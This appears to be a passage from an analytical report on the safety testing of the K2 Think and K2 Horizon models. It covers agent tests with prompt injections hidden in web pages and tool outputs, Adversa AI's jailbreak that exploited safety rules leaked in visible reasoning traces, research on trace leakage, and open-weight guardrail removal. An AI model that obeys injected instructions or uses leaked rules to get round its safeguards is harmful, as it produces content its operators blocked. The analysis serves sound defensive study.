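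The K2 Team also tested K2 Horizon as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. In this much harder test, the model fully refused only 46.9% of 254 malicious tasks. In 40 of the tasks, the harmful instructions were hidden in a web page, file or tool output that the agent came across while doing a legitimate job. K2 Horizon fully refused just one of these 40 tasks. The other models also did badly on them, and the best, GLM-5.2, refused nine.

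The team concludes that the model detects danger mainly from explicit wording rather than from what an action would do. K2 Think's scores on HarmfulQ and PhysicalSafety suggest a similar problem, although the two models differ in base model and training.

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, the K2 Team draws conclusions about deployment. It considers the larger models suitable for chat with further testing and outside safeguards, but says its results don't support letting any K2 Horizon model work unattended as an agent. The evaluation excludes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The team cautions that its scores are probably optimistic because no attacker adapted to the model's responses. The same caution applies to K2 Think's results on 23 datasets, because the prompts were fixed in advance and a real attacker can read a refusal and try again.

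## The jailbreak reported by Adversa AI

Alex Polyakov, co-founder of Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, reported that the reasoning traces on the K2 Think website revealed some of the system's safety instructions. He said this helped him obtain content the model should have refused, and he called the weakness "partial prompt leaking". He tested the live website and could adapt his prompts to its responses, which a fixed set of test prompts does not allow.

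### Timing and response

Press accounts differ on how quickly he succeeded. Nelson's headline on the trade site Dark Reading, *‘K2 Think’ AI Model Jailbroken Mere Hours After Release*, put it within hours, as did Çıtak (2025) in *UAE’s new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release*. Business of Tech (2025), a news service for IT companies, put it at two days.

Both may be right, because Polyakov could have found the weakness on the first day and published it later. MBZUAI announced the launch on 9 September, and Adversa AI's post, *AI Reasoning Leakage Vulnerability*, is dated 11 September. The post doesn't include a time of discovery, so the dates support only that he found the weakness within about two days of the launch.

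The speed of the jailbreak isn't strong evidence that K2 Think was unusually weak. The fullest press account, SecurityWeek's *UAE's K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features*, links to the magazine's earlier stories that testers jailbroke GPT-5 "with ease" and that Grok-4 was jailbroken two days after its release.

Neither MBZUAI nor G42 appears to have replied publicly, and Adversa doesn't say whether it told them before publishing. There is no public record of a fix to the website. The only documented change is the release of K2 Think V2 in January 2026, which MBZUAI did not present as a response to the jailbreak. IFM may have changed the website's instructions or filters without announcing it. But Cheng and colleagues had invited people to stress-test a service that IFM would improve "in the open", and a dated note on what went wrong would have fitted that promise.

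### What a single demonstration can establish

The demonstration shows that this failure was possible on the deployed website. The developers' scores can't be used to establish this, because Cheng and colleagues don't say which version of K2 Think they tested. Polyakov didn't need special access, because users could open the whole trace by clicking on an answer. Adversa published screenshots of the resulting output on car theft and malware.

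The attack's success rate is much less clear. Adversa AI writes that the model becomes "completely compromised in just 5-6 tries", and lists success rates of 0% for each of the first four attempts and 100% for the fifth. It doesn't give the number of trials, and the figures look more like an illustration than measurements. The press accounts include no success rate or comparison with other models.

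Suppose, generously, that Adversa tried its finished approach once on each of the two subjects and it worked both times. The lower end of the exact 95% interval for the true success rate is then

$$\sqrt{0.025} \approx 0.16$$

so the results would fit an attack that works one time in six as well as one that always works. Even this assumes that Adversa didn't try other subjects and fail.

It is also unclear how much the visible traces helped. To find out, someone would have to show the traces to one group of attackers, hide them from another, and compare the results. The developers' own scores suggest that a persistent attacker might have succeeded anyway. If a safe score $s$ is the share of safe responses, and an attacker makes five independent attempts without learning anything from the failures, the chance that at least one succeeds is

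$$1 - s^5$$

For Do-Anything-Now, the role-play attack on which K2 Think scored 0.43, that comes to about 99%. For Gandalf Ignore, on which it scored 0.87, it is about 50%. These numbers are probably too high for any one request, because a model that refuses something once is likely to refuse it again, and the website may have had safeguards that the tested version lacked. The traces probably made Polyakov's work easier, but we can't tell from this case by how much.

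The disclosed rules may also not have been real. A trace is text the model generates, and a model can refer to rules nobody gave it. The system prompt in IFM's published code does not mention harmful requests, so either the website used a different prompt or the model made the rules up. Adversa reports that the same rules came up consistently, which suggests they came from a real prompt, but only IFM could confirm this.

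Adversa doesn't report checking whether the output would have worked, or whether it went beyond what a web search would find. It also has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious. Its post calls the attack "devastating" and ends with an advertisement for its testing platform. This is a reason to discount the broader claims, though not to doubt the screenshots. The press coverage doesn't independently confirm the attack, because the articles rely on Polyakov and none describes anyone else repeating it. Business of Tech concluded that AI is "not ready for enterprise trust", which is far more than one jailbreak can support.

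### What the developers' tests could have missed

The developers had already reported that prompt extraction was K2 Think's worst result in their tests, so a careful reader would have expected the website to leak its instructions. But Cheng and colleagues don't say whether they looked for leaks in the reasoning traces, which the website showed to everyone.

If they didn't, their tests could have missed the problem entirely. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request but repeats its safety rules in the trace. A jailbreak test that grades only the final answer would count this as safe. A prompt-extraction test might also miss it, because its prompts ask for the protected text, and here the model would disclose that text while refusing a different request. The most useful point in Adversa's post is that testers who check only whether attacks succeed will overlook the information that failed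 attacks reveal.

Researchers had described this kind of leak before K2 Think came out. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (August 2025) tested whether models would withhold information when instructed to. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password to unauthorized users in its answers, but often revealed it in the reasoning summaries that Google's API provides.

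Telling a model to keep private data out of its reasoning doesn't seem to help much. *Leaky Thoughts* (June 2025) instructed models to use placeholders for personal data in their reasoning traces. Most models did so less than 1% of the time, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, only 5%. Models also sometimes confused the trace with the answer, so private data ended up in both.

The length of K2 Think's reasoning may make leakage worse. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites studies in which longer reasoning leaked more, and K2 Think's responses averaged roughly 20,000 to 30,000 tokens on its four mathematics tests, though its refusals are presumably much shorter. Still, by September 2025 enough work had been published to make checking the traces an obvious precaution for a website that displayed them. IFM did examine traces separately three months later, in its password test of K2-V2.

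### The dispute over visible reasoning

Polyakov told SecurityWeek the case was proof that "explainability and security may be fundamentally incompatible". He said developers must choose between a transparent system that people can hack and an opaque one that people can't trust.

His other statements are more moderate. Adversa's post ends by looking forward to systems that are "both transparent and secure", and it lists ways to build them. A second article, *MBZUAI’s K2 Think AI model jailbroken after public release* (Çıtak, 2025), reports that Polyakov praised the ambition behind K2 Think's openness and called it the first "national-scale" model to show its full reasoning in such detail.

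Polyakov told SecurityWeek that most mainstream chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, don't show users their full reasoning or safety logic. If so, the attack doesn't directly apply to them, but the Gemini result suggests that they may still be vulnerable, since even a summary of the reasoning can leak information. DeepSeek is an odd example, because anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 can read its complete traces, and *Leaky Thoughts* examined them. The case is most relevant to products that display their reasoning and depend on confidential instructions.

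One reply to Polyakov is that a safeguard that works only while it is secret is a weak one. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, hiding K2 Think's traces would leave the real fault in place, because a user who knew the rules could still talk the model out of following them. It would be better to train the model to refuse harmful requests whatever a user says about its rules, and to check its answers with a separate filter.

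This is a good argument, but the comparison with ciphers isn't exact, because a language model has no equivalent of a key. Its refusals are learned tendencies that fail some of the time, so anything that makes an attacker try more times has some value. Secrecy can reasonably be an extra layer of protection, as long as the operator assumes the instructions will eventually leak. K2 Think's prompt-extraction score suggests they would have leaked even without visible traces.

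Another reply is that a website can keep its safety instructions out of the displayed reasoning and still show the rest. Adversa itself recommends filtering out references to specific rules. The website can let the model work from the full trace and edit only the copy that the user sees. This would avoid the problem reported in *Leaky Thoughts*, where anonymizing the reasoning made models considerably less useful. Because K2 Think is fast, the website could check even a long response within seconds, before showing any of it.

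A filter that looks for exact wording will miss a paraphrase, and the Gemini summaries show that rewriting a trace doesn't reliably remove confidential information. A simpler option is to hide the trace only when the model refuses. Users would still see the working for mathematics problems, where they most need it, but would find it harder to tell why the model had refused a harmless question.

Adversa also suggests limiting how quickly a user can retry after a refusal, which is a minor inconvenience for ordinary users. Its idea of planting fake rules in the traces is worse, because the traces were shown to build trust and users can't trust traces that contain deliberate falsehoods.

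The strongest case for leaving reasoning readable is that people use it to find mistakes. Someone who gets a wrong answer to a long calculation can look for the step where it went wrong. Researchers can also notice problems that don't show in the final answer, such as reasoning about breaking an instruction followed by an answer that looks normal. The studies of leakage are an example, because researchers had to read the traces to measure what models disclose in them. Traces are useful for finding mistakes even though they're an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer.

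SecurityWeek connects the dispute to laws such as the EU AI Act, which it describes as requiring that users be able to understand how a model reached its conclusion. Even on that description, explaining a decision doesn't require publishing every word of a trace. A bank could tell an applicant which factors led it to refuse a loan without revealing its fraud checks. The conflict Polyakov describes is therefore real for raw traces but much weaker for explanations in general.

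### What open weights change

The website's safeguards don't apply to private copies of K2 Think. Anyone running one can read every trace and make as many attempts as their hardware allows. IFM's terms of use forbid harmful activities and make the user "solely responsible" for the results, but they don't technically restrict what a private copy can do.

A July 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that guardrails are "probably removable for all open-weight models". It warns that a release is therefore "potentially catastrophically irreversible", since the developer can't recall the copies. The article recommends that developers test how well a model's safeguards resist removal before they publish its weights. Cheng and colleagues report no such test for K2 Think.

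Polyakov's discovery added little to what the release had already made possible for a capable attacker. It mattered more for people who would never run a model themselves. At 16 bits per parameter, K2 Think's weights take up about 64 GB, more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory, and running them takes some skill. The website was free and needed only a browser, so casual users could use a jailbreak there.

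IFM could also fix the website for every visitor at once. That fix would not protect another company that had built K2 Think into its own product. If that company displayed the traces, its confidential instructions could leak in the same way. The *CTC Sentinel* article argues that safety obligations should extend along the supply chain to companies that host models for others, which would cover at least some of these cases.
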